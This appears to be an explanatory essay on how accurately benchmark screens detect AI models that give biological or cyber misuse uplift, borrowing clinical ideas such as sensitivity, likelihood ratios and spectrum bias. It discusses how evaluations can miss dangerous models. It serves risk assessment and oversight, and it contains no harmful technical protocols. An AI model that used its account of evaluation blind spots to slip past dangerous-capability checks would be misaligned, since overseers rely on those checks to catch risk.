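# Spectrum bias and diagnostic accuracy in screening AI models for misuse uplift

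## What is uplift screening, and how is a test's accuracy measured?

Uplift screening is the use of cheap tests to pick out AI models that might help people cause serious harm, for instance with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack. A flagged model goes on to slower, more expensive study, gets stronger safeguards, or both. By April 2026 twelve developers had published safety policies, and Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes such policies as if-then commitments: if a model's capabilities cross a threshold, the developer must add a particular safeguard or restrict the release. The test, or screen, is usually a set of questions (items) that a computer can mark. Most of the public evidence on screens concerns biology.

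A screen's diagnostic accuracy is how well it picks out the right models. Medicine has a well-developed way of measuring this, and to use it we must first define what the screen is meant to detect.

### Uplift

Uplift is the increase in what a person can do with an AI model over what the same person could do with other available tools, usually the internet. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a simple measure of it:

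U = (performance of people with the model) ÷ (performance of people without it)

A ratio of 1 means that the model added nothing. If people without the model always fail, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a newly created ability. The ratio depends heavily on the baseline. Ho and Berg (2025) noticed in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that the developer Anthropic had set a fivefold threshold for a planning trial in which people with only the internet scored 25%. Five times 25% is 125%, so no model could have met the threshold unless the marking scheme allowed scores above 100%.

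A model's own score does not measure uplift. Suppose a model answers 95% of a question set correctly, and a novice with a search engine gets 93%. The model provides almost no uplift on those questions despite its high score. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result from comparing groups with and without a model across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) scenarios. The model passed the threshold for expert-level instruction in every domain, but the comparison detected no scientific uplift in the chemical domain.

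The same model can also give different uplift to different people. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, while state programmes may gain less in relative terms because they are already good at the work, though a small gain could still matter more for them. Uplift also varies by task. In the public results that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had a ratio of 2.5 for drafting plans and 1.82 on a laboratory reconstruction task, so it would exceed a threshold of 2 on the first task but not the second. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) separates knowledge-based uplift from "real uplift", meaning what people with no laboratory experience can do at the bench.

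Measured uplift also depends on the baseline. OpenAI's policy compares a novice using the model with a novice who has unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Amazon's policy uses "other publicly available research or tools" as its baseline, which improves every year and now includes other AI models. A new model could show large uplift against OpenAI's baseline and hardly any against Amazon's.

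### Three kinds of evidence

Developers draw on automated tests, expert red-teaming and human-uplift trials.

Automated tests are the easiest to repeat, because once someone has written the questions and answers, each new model can take the test with little human work. LAB-Bench, a common one, has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on general biology research. Newer tests give the model software tools and a task to complete. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) gave eight models computer-based biology tasks of this sort and scored the output automatically. For comparison, they paid expert biologists $200 per finished task. The experts worked 175 hours, and the fees for the 34 attempts behind the published averages come to about $6,800.

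The most important question set for the uplift debate is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the biosecurity group SecureBio built with the Center for AI Safety. It tests "practical troubleshooting assistance" for laboratory virology, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a developer's safety report. Each item describes a laboratory scenario, often with an image, and asks about a practical problem that a working virologist would have to solve. The items rely on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing the work and seldom write down, and the item writers meant the answers to be impossible to find online. The test has 322 items, according to Zhang. Ho and Berg report that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-areas. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that the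 best models scored about 52% by July 2026.

The models beat the virologists on the virologists' own questions, but the implications for uplift are much less clear, because the comparison didn't include novices trying to do virology with a model's help. Ho and Berg think a poor score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, while a good score is "highly ambiguous". METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that companies used to cite below-expert scores to help rule out risk, and that on most biology benchmarks they no longer can.

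In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers, probing the model for dangerous help and judging how good that help is. This gets closer to real misuse than a fixed set of questions because the experts can follow up, rephrase and push. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that red-teaming tends to stop once harmful content appears, and that published reports rarely say what the same people could have managed with a web search. Red-teaming can therefore show that a model will give dangerous help without showing how much the help adds. The result also depends on which experts took part. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes red-teaming and uplift studies as the most comprehensive options but also as resource-intensive, though dollar figures for red-teaming are hard to find.

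A human-uplift trial measures the difference directly. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model, give both groups the same tasks, and compare the results. Vaccaro and colleagues want a third arm in which the model works alone, to catch cases where the person merely passes on the model's answer. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who run such studies, in biology and other fields. The 16 studies they discussed ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and seven of them looked at misuse. Some trials are done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), for example, novices worked through items from existing question sets. Other trials take place in a laboratory. METR describes one, run with the research group Active Site, in which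 153 novices spent eight weeks on basic laboratory tasks with either AI models or only the internet.

That laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. METR compares this with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, which seem to be the costs of building the tests. On those figures, a good question set is not obviously cheaper than a trial. It is cheaper to reuse, but METR adds that this advantage shrinks when models become too capable for a test to measure within months.

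The bigger difference is speed. A developer typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, and four frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. METR proposes running in-depth trials perhaps twice a year and using them to validate the quick tests that developers apply to every model in between.

### The clinical vocabulary

Doctors work under a similar constraint. A biopsy may settle whether a patient has a disease, but doctors can't biopsy everyone, so they start with a blood test. To measure the blood test's accuracy, researchers give the same patients both tests and count how often the results agree. The table below applies the medical terms to AI. Its right-hand column is an analogy and does not describe settled practice among AI evaluators.

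| Clinical term | In medicine | In uplift screening |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | A person who may have the disease | An AI model |
| Target condition | The disease | Uplift above a stated size for a stated kind of user |
| Index test | The blood test or scan under study | The screen, such as a benchmark score with a cut-off |
| Reference standard | The best available way to decide who has the disease | A human-uplift trial |

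The cut-off is needed to turn a benchmark score into a yes-or-no decision. For example, a developer might flag every model that scores above the average virologist on the VCT and pass the rest.

Suppose 40 models have all been through both the screen and a trial. In the trial, 10 of them give uplift above the chosen size and 30 do not. The screen flags 9 of the 10 and 6 of the 30.

| | Uplift | No uplift | Total |
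|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 24 | 25 |
| Total | 10 | 30 | 40 |

Four measures can be calculated from this table. Their definitions come from *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016), with models in place of patients.

- Sensitivity is the share of models with uplift that the screen flags: 9 ÷ 10 = 90%.
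- Specificity is the share of models without uplift that the screen does not flag: 24 ÷ 30 = 80%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged models that do give uplift: 9 ÷ 15 = 60%.
- Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged models that do not: 24 ÷ 25 = 96%.

Sensitivity and specificity run down the columns. They start from the truth about a model and ask what the screen will do. The predictive values run along the rows, from the screen's result to the truth, and this is the direction a developer needs, since with a new model the result is all the developer has. People mix the two up easily. This screen catches 90% of the models with uplift, and yet 4 in 10 of its flags are false alarms, because models without uplift are three times as common and a fifth of them trip it. (Sensitivity and specificity also combine into likelihood ratios, which say how far a result should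 move an estimate of risk.)

If the developers had screened first and run trials only on flagged models, they would have needed 15 trials instead of 40. At the Active Site price, that is $28.5 million instead of $76 million. The real saving would be smaller because, as METR notes, most of a trial's costs are fixed and adding another model to one is straightforward. Screening first would also have meant releasing one model that gives uplift, shown in the lower left cell of the table, without a trial.

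A lower cut-off could catch that model too, but it might also flag 12 of the 30 harmless models instead of 6. Sensitivity would then rise to 100%, specificity would fall to 60%, and the positive predictive value would drop to 10 ÷ 22, or about 45%. Choosing between the two cut-offs requires a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. Vaccaro and colleagues hold that in this field a missed danger is worse than a false alarm. They are discussing the statistics of trials, but the same reasoning would favour a low cut-off on a screen.

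### Where the analogy is loose

The table sorts models into two columns, but uplift is a matter of degree. Medicine has the same problem. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the example of diabetes, which is diagnosed by convention at 7.0 mmL/L on a continuous scale of blood glucose. Measurement error can easily put a patient near that threshold in the wrong column, but it matters little for a patient far from it. Models can also fall near a threshold. In one series of trials, Anthropic had set a twofold gain in advance as its signal, and the result for Claude Opus 4.5 was 1.97. Anterola and colleagues observe that the company published these ratios from small samples without confidence intervals, so there is no good way to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

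There are also few models to test, and many of them are related. A clinical study can enrol hundreds of unrelated people, but models in one family share a developer and much of their architecture, training data or training method. An evaluator therefore learns less from ten models in two families than a doctor would from ten unrelated patients. Even if the ten models with uplift in the invented table were unrelated and the test caught nine of them, the usual 95% interval for its true sensitivity would run from about 56% to just under 100%. What people can do with a model can also change after the test. METR mentions that outside developers may need months to build the tools that bring out a model's full usefulness, and by then the test result describes something slightly different from what people are using.

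The target condition is the least clearly defined part. Committees choose the cut-off for diabetes and doctors mostly use the same one, but each AI developer writes its own threshold. OpenAI's threshold for "High" biological capability concerns novices who want to make known threats. Google DeepMind's concerns "low to medium resourced actors" and additional expected harm "at severe scale". Amazon's refers to "material uplift" to a non-expert, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that the policy never defines how much uplift is material. Zhang found that the policies of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia do not describe an attacker. A model could have the target condition under one policy and lack it under another, and the same screen with the same cut-off would then have two different sensitivities. As Anterola and colleagues note, Anthropic has written that "it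 is hard to be confident" whether a model passes its lower biological and chemical threshold.

### Published accuracy figures

Nobody appears to have published the sensitivity or specificity of any benchmark against measured uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the paper on the Active Site trial, says that whether strong benchmark performance translates into better human performance in physical laboratories "remains understudied". Vaccaro and colleagues propose a regression to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. They would keep human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift crosses a set limit. They give the form of the equation but no fitted coefficients, so its accuracy is unknown.

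The closest available comparison is a table by Anterola and colleagues that lists VCT scores beside uplift evidence for seven models. The scores range from about 30% for GPT-4o to about 52% for GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview has none. The uplift column mixes trial ratios, red-teaming and the developers' own verdicts, such as "modest". Another column gives each model's threshold status, but the developers assessed their own models and applied the label to several as a precaution. Only Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 have both a VCT score and a numerical uplift ratio. They come from one developer and one model family, with VCT scores of about 35% and 38% and ratios of 1.82 and 1.97. Both ratios are below a twofold threshold, so neither model counts as a positive case and sensitivity can't be calculated.

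## How much should a screening result change the estimated risk?

In the invented group of 40 models, 60% of the flagged models gave uplift. That figure holds only where a quarter of all the models screened give uplift. A developer whose new model closely resembles several harmless predecessors should start from a lower estimate, so its estimate after a flag will also be lower. Developers can use likelihood ratios to apply a screen's accuracy to a different starting estimate.

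### Likelihood ratios and Bayes' rule

The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability in a model with uplift divided by its probability in a model without uplift. A screen with two possible results has two ratios, which Usher-Smith and colleagues define as follows:

positive likelihood ratio = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

negative likelihood ratio = (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity

The invented screen had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. Its positive ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5, so a flag is 4.5 times as likely in a model with uplift as in one without. Its negative ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.8 = 0.125. A ratio of 1 would mean the result carried no information. *Data processing of qualitative results from an interlaboratory comparison*, a paper on tests for a plant disease, repeats a rule of thumb that ratios above 10 or below 0.1 often settle a question, while ratios between 2 and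 5 shift the estimate only a little.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when evidence arrives, is simplest in odds. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 25% becomes 0.25 ÷ 0.75, or 1 to 3. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

If the estimated risk before screening (the prior) is 25%, the odds are 1/3. A flag multiplies those odds by 4.5, which gives 1.5, or a probability of 1.5 ÷ 2.5 = 60%. This matches the 9 out of 15 in the original table.

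| Prior | Prior odds | After a flag | After no flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 to 3 | 60% | 4% |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 19% | 0.7% |

If two models have different estimated risks before screening, the same flag can leave one probably giving uplift and the other probably not. The prior estimate has to come from a source other than the screen, such as trials of earlier models. The screen's likelihood ratios can also shift when the mix of models changes.

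The negative likelihood ratio is especially uncertain here because it is estimated from only one missed model. If sensitivity were 56%, the bottom of its 95% interval, the ratio would be 0.55, and an unflagged model with a 25% prior would still have about a 15% chance of giving uplift.

### Ratios for score bands

A cut-off loses information because a model one point above it counts the same as a model with a perfect score. But the definition in *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for clinicians, covers any "given test result", and a result can be a range of scores. Suppose the 40 invented models are divided into four score bands, with the old cut-off between the second and third.

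| Score | With uplift (of 10) | Without uplift (of 30) | Likelihood ratio | 25% prior becomes | 5% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well above the cut-off | 5 | 1 | 15 | 83% | 44% |
| Just above | 4 | 5 | 2.4 | 44% | 11% |
| Just below | 1 | 6 | 0.5 | 14% | 2.6% |
| Well below | 0 | 18 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The difference matters most for models that score just below the cut-off. A developer who knows only that such a model wasn't flagged will lower a 25% prior to 4%, even though the model's score supports an estimate of 14%.

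The zeros in the bottom row are due to chance in a small sample. If one in ten models with uplift scored that low, a sample of ten models with uplift would include none with a score that low about a third of the time. Each extra band leaves fewer models for estimating each ratio, and the handful of models that have been through trials so far is too small to fill even two bands properly.

### Why two similar benchmarks count for less than two

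Developers usually report several benchmarks. Suppose a second screen, also with a positive likelihood ratio of 4.5, flags the same model. Multiplying the ratios gives about 20, which would raise a 5% prior to 52%.

The multiplication is valid only if the screens are conditionally independent. Among models without uplift, a flag from one screen must not make a flag from the other more likely, and the same must hold among models with uplift. Two virology question sets would almost certainly violate this condition, because a harmless model that has learned a lot of virology will do well on both.

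Multiplying the likelihood ratios of similar tests can greatly overstate the evidence. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives counts for 1,309 patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. A positive result had a likelihood ratio of about 9 each time, so multiplication would give about 85 for two positives. The actual ratio was about 16, because 8 of the 10 patients with cancer and 63 of the 1,299 without it tested positive twice. A second positive therefore raised the odds of cancer by a factor of only 1.8. A second negative added no reassurance, because the second test also missed the one cancer that the first had missed. Ten cancers is a very small sample, but a developer who offers a string of low scores as proof of safety has reason to worry about the same problem, because tests built alike may all miss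 the same dangerous model.

Two different benchmarks overlap less than one test taken twice, but it is unclear how much less. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one underlying factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten general benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, though a coding test and a hard general-knowledge test hardly correlated. Both analyses pool all models, so some of the correlation could come from real differences in uplift. That part would not invalidate multiplying the benchmarks' likelihood ratios, but only trial results could separate it from the rest.

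Benchmarks on the same subject can also disagree. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found that benchmarks with the same capability label ranked models consistently, while benchmarks with the same safety label did not. ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench are both meant to test a model's grasp of laboratory procedures, but GPT-4o scored 53% on ProtocolQA and 17% on BioLP-bench, and an older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48% and 7.1%. BioLP-bench's creator pointed out this gap in a comment on *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a 2024 blog post, and added that nobody knew the cause.

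When two findings may be strongly correlated but no one has measured the dependence, a developer can follow the cautious rule in *Honey authenticity*, a paper on detecting adulterated honey, and use only one of the two ratios. The same caution applies to the prior. A developer who has already raised the prior because a model is generally strong shouldn't then apply the full ratio for a high benchmark score, which may reflect the same general strength.

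### Is a low score on an easy test reassuring?

Luca Righetti, who worked at Open Philanthropy, argued in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024) that such tests have a "weird one-directionality". A model that can't troubleshoot a written laboratory procedure probably can't coach a beginner through one, but a model that can may still be little use to a beginner who doesn't know what to ask or lacks the manual skill to follow the advice.

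An easy test has a negative likelihood ratio near 0 and a positive likelihood ratio not far above 1, because nearly all models with uplift score highly, and so do many models without it. For example, a hypothetical easy test with a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 30% has a negative ratio of 0.01 ÷ 0.3, or about 0.03, and a positive ratio of 0.99 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4. If the prior probability of uplift is 25%, a low score lowers it to about 1%, while a high score raises it only to about 32%.

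The argument is sound for a test with those properties, but it is hard to know whether a real test has them. In *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, Righetti argues that for a failure to be reassuring, the test must be clearly easier than helping a novice, and the model must clearly fail it. The post applies these conditions to three multiple-choice tests that OpenAI cited in 2024 as evidence that its o1-preview model could not give novices meaningful help with laboratory work.

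ProtocolQA was easy enough for a failure to be informative, but o1-preview didn't fail it. The final model scored 81%, against about 79% for human experts with Google. A near-final version scored 69.1% on a set of questions about tacit knowledge, but OpenAI gave no expert score, so readers couldn't tell whether that was a failure. The model did fall short on Cloning Scenarios, a test about planning multi-step DNA work, where it scored 39.4%, against 60% for experts and 20% for guessing. But that test isn't clearly easier than helping a novice. Experts need special software and between 10 minutes and an hour for each question, and a novice might never face a problem that hard. If models with uplift often fail a test, its sensitivity is low, and a failure is only weak evidence that a model lacks uplift.

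A model can also score low because of how the developer tested it. Righetti points to a set of long written biology questions on which novices scored 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o's help. OpenAI later reported a score of about 0% for GPT-4o on its own. OpenAI may have changed the questions or the marking in between, but if it didn't, a screen that tested the model alone would have missed a large uplift. Giving a model better tools can also raise its score. Several months after the release of GPT-4 Turbo, a Google security team connected it to debugging tools and raised its score on a cyberattack benchmark from roughly 5–25% to 75–100%, depending on the task.

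A high score can substantially raise the estimated risk if the test is hard enough that few harmless models do well on it. With a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 98%, the positive likelihood ratio is 25, and a high score raises a 5% prior to 57%. The negative likelihood ratio is about 0.5, so a low score gives little reassurance. Righetti wants developers to design such hard tests in advance, working backwards from a trial in which novices attempt a harmless version of the whole task. The need for them has grown since then, because an easy test is uninformative once every new model scores high on it. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outscoring 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR.

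At an estimated risk of 32%, a developer's response should depend partly on who bears the burden of proof. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, read Righetti as assuming that policymakers will have to prove a model dangerous, and contrast this with the view of Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety". Both sides could accept the same two ratios and still disagree about who has to act while the answer is unclear. Anthropic took the cautious course with Claude Opus 4. Ho and Berg quote its explanation that it added stricter safeguards because "clearly ruling out" the risk was not possible.

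### When is a trial worth running?

The probability that justifies a trial depends on how harmful each of the two possible errors would be. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes both errors for safety evaluations, using cybersecurity as an example. An evaluation that misses a dangerous capability can lead to a dangerous release. An overly strict one needlessly restricts useful models, and people may stop trusting it by the time a real risk appears.

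Medicine has a formula for this trade-off. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer devised it for deciding when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain, and Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation. Adapted to models, it runs as follows. Let p be the probability that a model gives uplift. Let M be the cost of a miss, meaning how much worse it is to release a model with uplift untested than to put it through a trial first. Let C be the cost of a needless trial. Skipping the trial costs p × M on average, and running it costs (1 − p) × C. Assuming that the trial gives the right answer, it is worth running when

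p × M > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > 1 ÷ (1 + M/C)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless trial, the threshold for running a trial is 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) start with the threshold and work out the ratio of harms. A doctor who orders a prostate biopsy at a 10% risk of serious cancer treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a needless biopsy, and is willing to do ten biopsies to find one cancer. Similarly, a developer with a 2% threshold should be willing to run about 50 trials to find one model with uplift.

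With the invented screen, whose likelihood ratios are 4.5 and 0.125, a negative result lowers the estimated risk for the model with the 5% prior to 0.7%. This is below the threshold, so the developer can release the model without a trial. For the model with the 25% prior, a negative result lowers the risk only to 4%, which is still above the threshold, so the model needs a trial. The developer didn't need to screen that model, since both results lead to a trial.

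de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, explain how to find the range of priors in which a test can change the decision. With these numbers it runs from about 0.4% to 14%. Below 0.4%, even a flagged model stays under the 2% threshold. Above 14%, even an unflagged model stays over it. The range moves down as misses become more costly. If a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a needless trial, the threshold falls to 0.1%, and this screen can clear only models whose prior was already below about 0.8%.

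People don't always act on the threshold their own values imply. For one form of tuberculosis, de Rooij and colleagues report calculated treatment thresholds of around 2–3%, yet most physicians say they wouldn't treat a patient whose probability was below 20–50%. One explanation they discuss is that doctors are more troubled by harm they cause by treating than by harm they allow by not treating. AI developers have another reason to set the threshold too high, because they pay for a needless trial, while other people would bear most of the harm from a miss.

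### What forecasters made of a trial result

Putting a number on M requires estimating how much uplift would raise the chance of a disaster. The best available estimates are forecasts. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts predicted the outcome of the Active Site laboratory trial before they knew it.

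| Novices completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most respondents expected the models to help, but the trial found no significant difference. The virologists' predictions were furthest from the result, but there were 17 virologists, so the ranking of the groups is only suggestive.

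Survey respondents also estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Their median estimate was 0.3%. Three months later, after learning the trial's result, 65 of the 77 answered again. Twenty-six lowered their forecasts, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2%. They had also seen one another's forecasts, so the change can't be attributed to the trial's result alone.

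Respondents then imagined a repeat of the trial with newer models, in which 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet group. Assuming this fivefold uplift, their median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, a factor of about 2.3. The odds rose by almost the same factor because both probabilities are so low.

Nobody measured that number, although it looks like a likelihood ratio. Measuring one would require a record of many such trials, showing how often a fivefold result came before an outbreak and how often it didn't. A screen's likelihood ratio also answers a different question from the one the forecasters considered. It describes how well a result separates models with uplift from models without it. The forecasters took the uplift as given and judged how much it would matter when someone must also want to cause an outbreak and get through all the other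 steps. They disagreed far more about the original risk than about the change. A quarter of them put the original risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more.

The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), asked a different panel about a screening result. The median risk estimate among its 46 experts rose from 0.3% to 1.5% a year if AI matched a top team of virologists on the VCT. That is a fivefold increase for a result on a question set, whereas the later panel's estimate rose by a factor of 2.3 for a fivefold gain in a laboratory trial. The panels and the wording differed, but it is hard to see why the test score should raise the estimate more than the trial result. Most of the earlier panel also expected AI to reach that score after 2030, but o3 had reached it by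 April 2025. The later panel answered after that date and still gave a baseline of 0.3%.

Even so, the forecasts allow a rough check on the 50-to-1 cost ratio. A rise of 0.4 percentage points in the chance of a $1 trillion disaster is an expected loss of $4 billion. If one missed model were responsible for the whole rise, a ratio of 50 would put the cost of a needless trial at $80 million, which is plausible only if the trial held up a release. If the only cost were the Active Site trial's price of $1.9 million, the ratio would be about 2,100 and the threshold about 0.05%, so even the model with the 5% prior would stay above the threshold after passing the invented screen.

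## Why does a test's accuracy depend on the models it was tried on?

The calculations so far used the same two likelihood ratios, 4.5 and 0.125, for every new model. This works only if the screen makes errors as often on new models as it did on the invented 40. Medical researchers long made the same assumption about blood tests and scans, and some promising tests failed because it was wrong.

### A blood test for bowel cancer

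In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (1978), David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein gave two reasons why so many diagnostic tests had looked promising at first but proved worthless. Researchers had tried the tests on too narrow a range, or spectrum, of sick and healthy people, and they had not always kept the test reading independent of the diagnosis. One of the paper's examples was the test for carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), a protein that bowel tumours release into the blood.

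*Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*, by Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett, reports that in early results, levels of the protein CEA were high in 35 of 36 people with known advanced cancer of the colon or rectum, and much lower in normal people. Phil Gold, who helped discover CEA, recalls in Gold and Goldenberg's *The Carcinoembryonic Antigen (CEA)* how word spread that "the definitive test for bowel cancer was at hand".

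A screening test is most useful for finding cancer early, but CEA often missed early cancers. In one series that Gold and Goldenberg cite, CEA levels were high in 79% of patients at the most advanced of five stages but in only 18% at the earliest. The rate of false alarms also depended on who the controls were. In two large surveys, 95–98% of apparently healthy people were below a common cut-off, but more than 90% of people with chronic liver disease have high levels of CEA or similar substances.

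The protein CEA can be a poor test in one group of people and a good one in another. Doctors eventually stopped using it to look for new bowel cancers, though in 1979 more than half of the physicians in one study still thought this worthwhile. Doctors kept using it for patients who had already had surgery. In a study of over 300 such patients, two high readings in a row detected a returning cancer with 84% sensitivity and 100% specificity.

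### Why borderline models cause most of the errors

Usher-Smith and colleagues trace the problem to measurement error, which, as in the diabetes example, mostly misclassifies patients close to the cut-off. In the same way, it would mostly misclassify AI models close to a screen's threshold. For example, a screen might estimate a model's uplift ratio and flag the model if the estimate is above 2. If the screen's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, it will flag a model with a true ratio of 2.8 about 95% of the time, because only a large error would bring the estimate down to 2 or below. It will flag a model with a true ratio of 2.06 only about 55% of the time. It will also wrongly flag a model at 1.94 about 45% of the time and a model at 1.2 about 5% of the time.

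The screen's overall accuracy is an average of these rates, so it depends on how many models of each kind are in the group. Suppose that 90% of the models are clear cases and 10% are borderline, both among models with uplift and among models without it:

sensitivity = 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 55% = 91%

specificity = 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 55% = 91%

The specificity calculation uses the same numbers because the screen correctly leaves unflagged 95% of clearly weak models and 55% of those near the threshold. If 30% of the models are clear cases and 70% are near the threshold, sensitivity and specificity both fall to 67%.

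| Clear / borderline models | Sensitivity and specificity | Positive likelihood ratio | Negative likelihood ratio | 5% prior after a flag | 5% prior after no flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 / 10 | 91% | 10 | 0.10 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 30 / 70 | 67% | 2 | 0.49 | 10% | 2.5% |

Both rows use the same questions, marking and cut-off. Suppose a developer measures accuracy on the first group and then screens a model from the second. If the test doesn't flag the model, the developer will estimate its risk at 0.5% and release it without a trial, because the threshold for a trial in the earlier example was 2%. The correct estimate is 2.5%, which is high enough to require a trial.

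Even the second row overstates the test's accuracy for a model known to be borderline. The positive likelihood ratio would be 55 ÷ 45, or about 1.2, so the developer would learn almost nothing from a flag. *Spectrum bias*, a paper for general practitioners, describes the same problem with patients. A doctor usually needs to know how a test performs in a patient's own subgroup, but studies tend to report a weighted average over a broad population. AI developers are worse off, because they can't be sure which models are borderline until they have run the trial.

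Some false alarms come from other conditions that raise the test result, not from where the threshold is set. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the example of B-type natriuretic peptide, a blood marker that helps diagnose heart failure but can also be high in people with kidney failure. The AI equivalent is a harmless model that does well on a virology benchmark because it has learned a lot of virology. If the study's controls include no models like this, the screen's specificity will look better than it is.

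### Spectrum and prevalence

Prevalence is the share of models in a group that have the target condition. A change in prevalence alters the predictive values even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, whereas a change in spectrum alters sensitivity and specificity. The table below shows the positive predictive value of the invented screen.

| Prevalence of uplift | Mostly clear cases (90 / 10) | Mostly borderline cases (30 / 70) |
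|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 67% |
| 25% | 77% | 40% |
| 10% | 53% | 18% |

A developer can account for a lower prevalence by starting with a lower prior, but that won't correct for a different spectrum of models, because the likelihood ratio will also be wrong.

Usher-Smith and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical doctor choosing a test for bacterial infection. One study compared 40 infected patients from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from the orthopaedic clinic, and found that the test's sensitivity and specificity were both 97%. About 96% of the people who tested positive were infected. The doctor knows that only about 10% of his own patients with these symptoms have a bacterial infection, so he lowers the 96% to 78%. But a second study, done in the general population, found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. On those figures, only 50% of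 his patients with a positive result would be infected, so adjusting for prevalence alone corrected less than half of the error.

Prevalence and spectrum often change together. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated a population whose true blood measurements followed a bell curve, and counted everyone at 7 or above as diseased. They then moved the curve up and down to change the prevalence. When few people had the disease, most of those who did were just above 7, so sensitivity was low. Most healthy people were far below 7, so specificity was high. Across the simulation, sensitivity and specificity varied by 30% and the likelihood ratios changed tenfold.

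Accuracy also depended on the shape of the distribution. At a prevalence of 20%, the single bell curve gave a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. When the simulated population had two humps, one healthy and one diseased, sensitivity rose to 98% and specificity to 99%, because fewer people were near the line between healthy and diseased.

Real tests don't always behave like this. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier studies). Only about a third of the meta-analyses found a statistically significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. Where specificity fell, it fell by 0.1 to 0.5 points for each additional percentage point of prevalence.

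### Spectrum effect or spectrum bias?

A test can be more accurate in one group than in another even when no one has made a mistake. Usher-Smith and colleagues mention an exercise test for heart disease whose positive likelihood ratio was 17.0 in people with lower blood pressure and 3.8 in people with higher blood pressure. For this reason, Mulherin and Miller (2002) proposed the term "spectrum effect" in place of "spectrum bias". Both terms are still useful if "effect" refers to the difference between the groups and "bias" to the error of applying one group's figure to the other.

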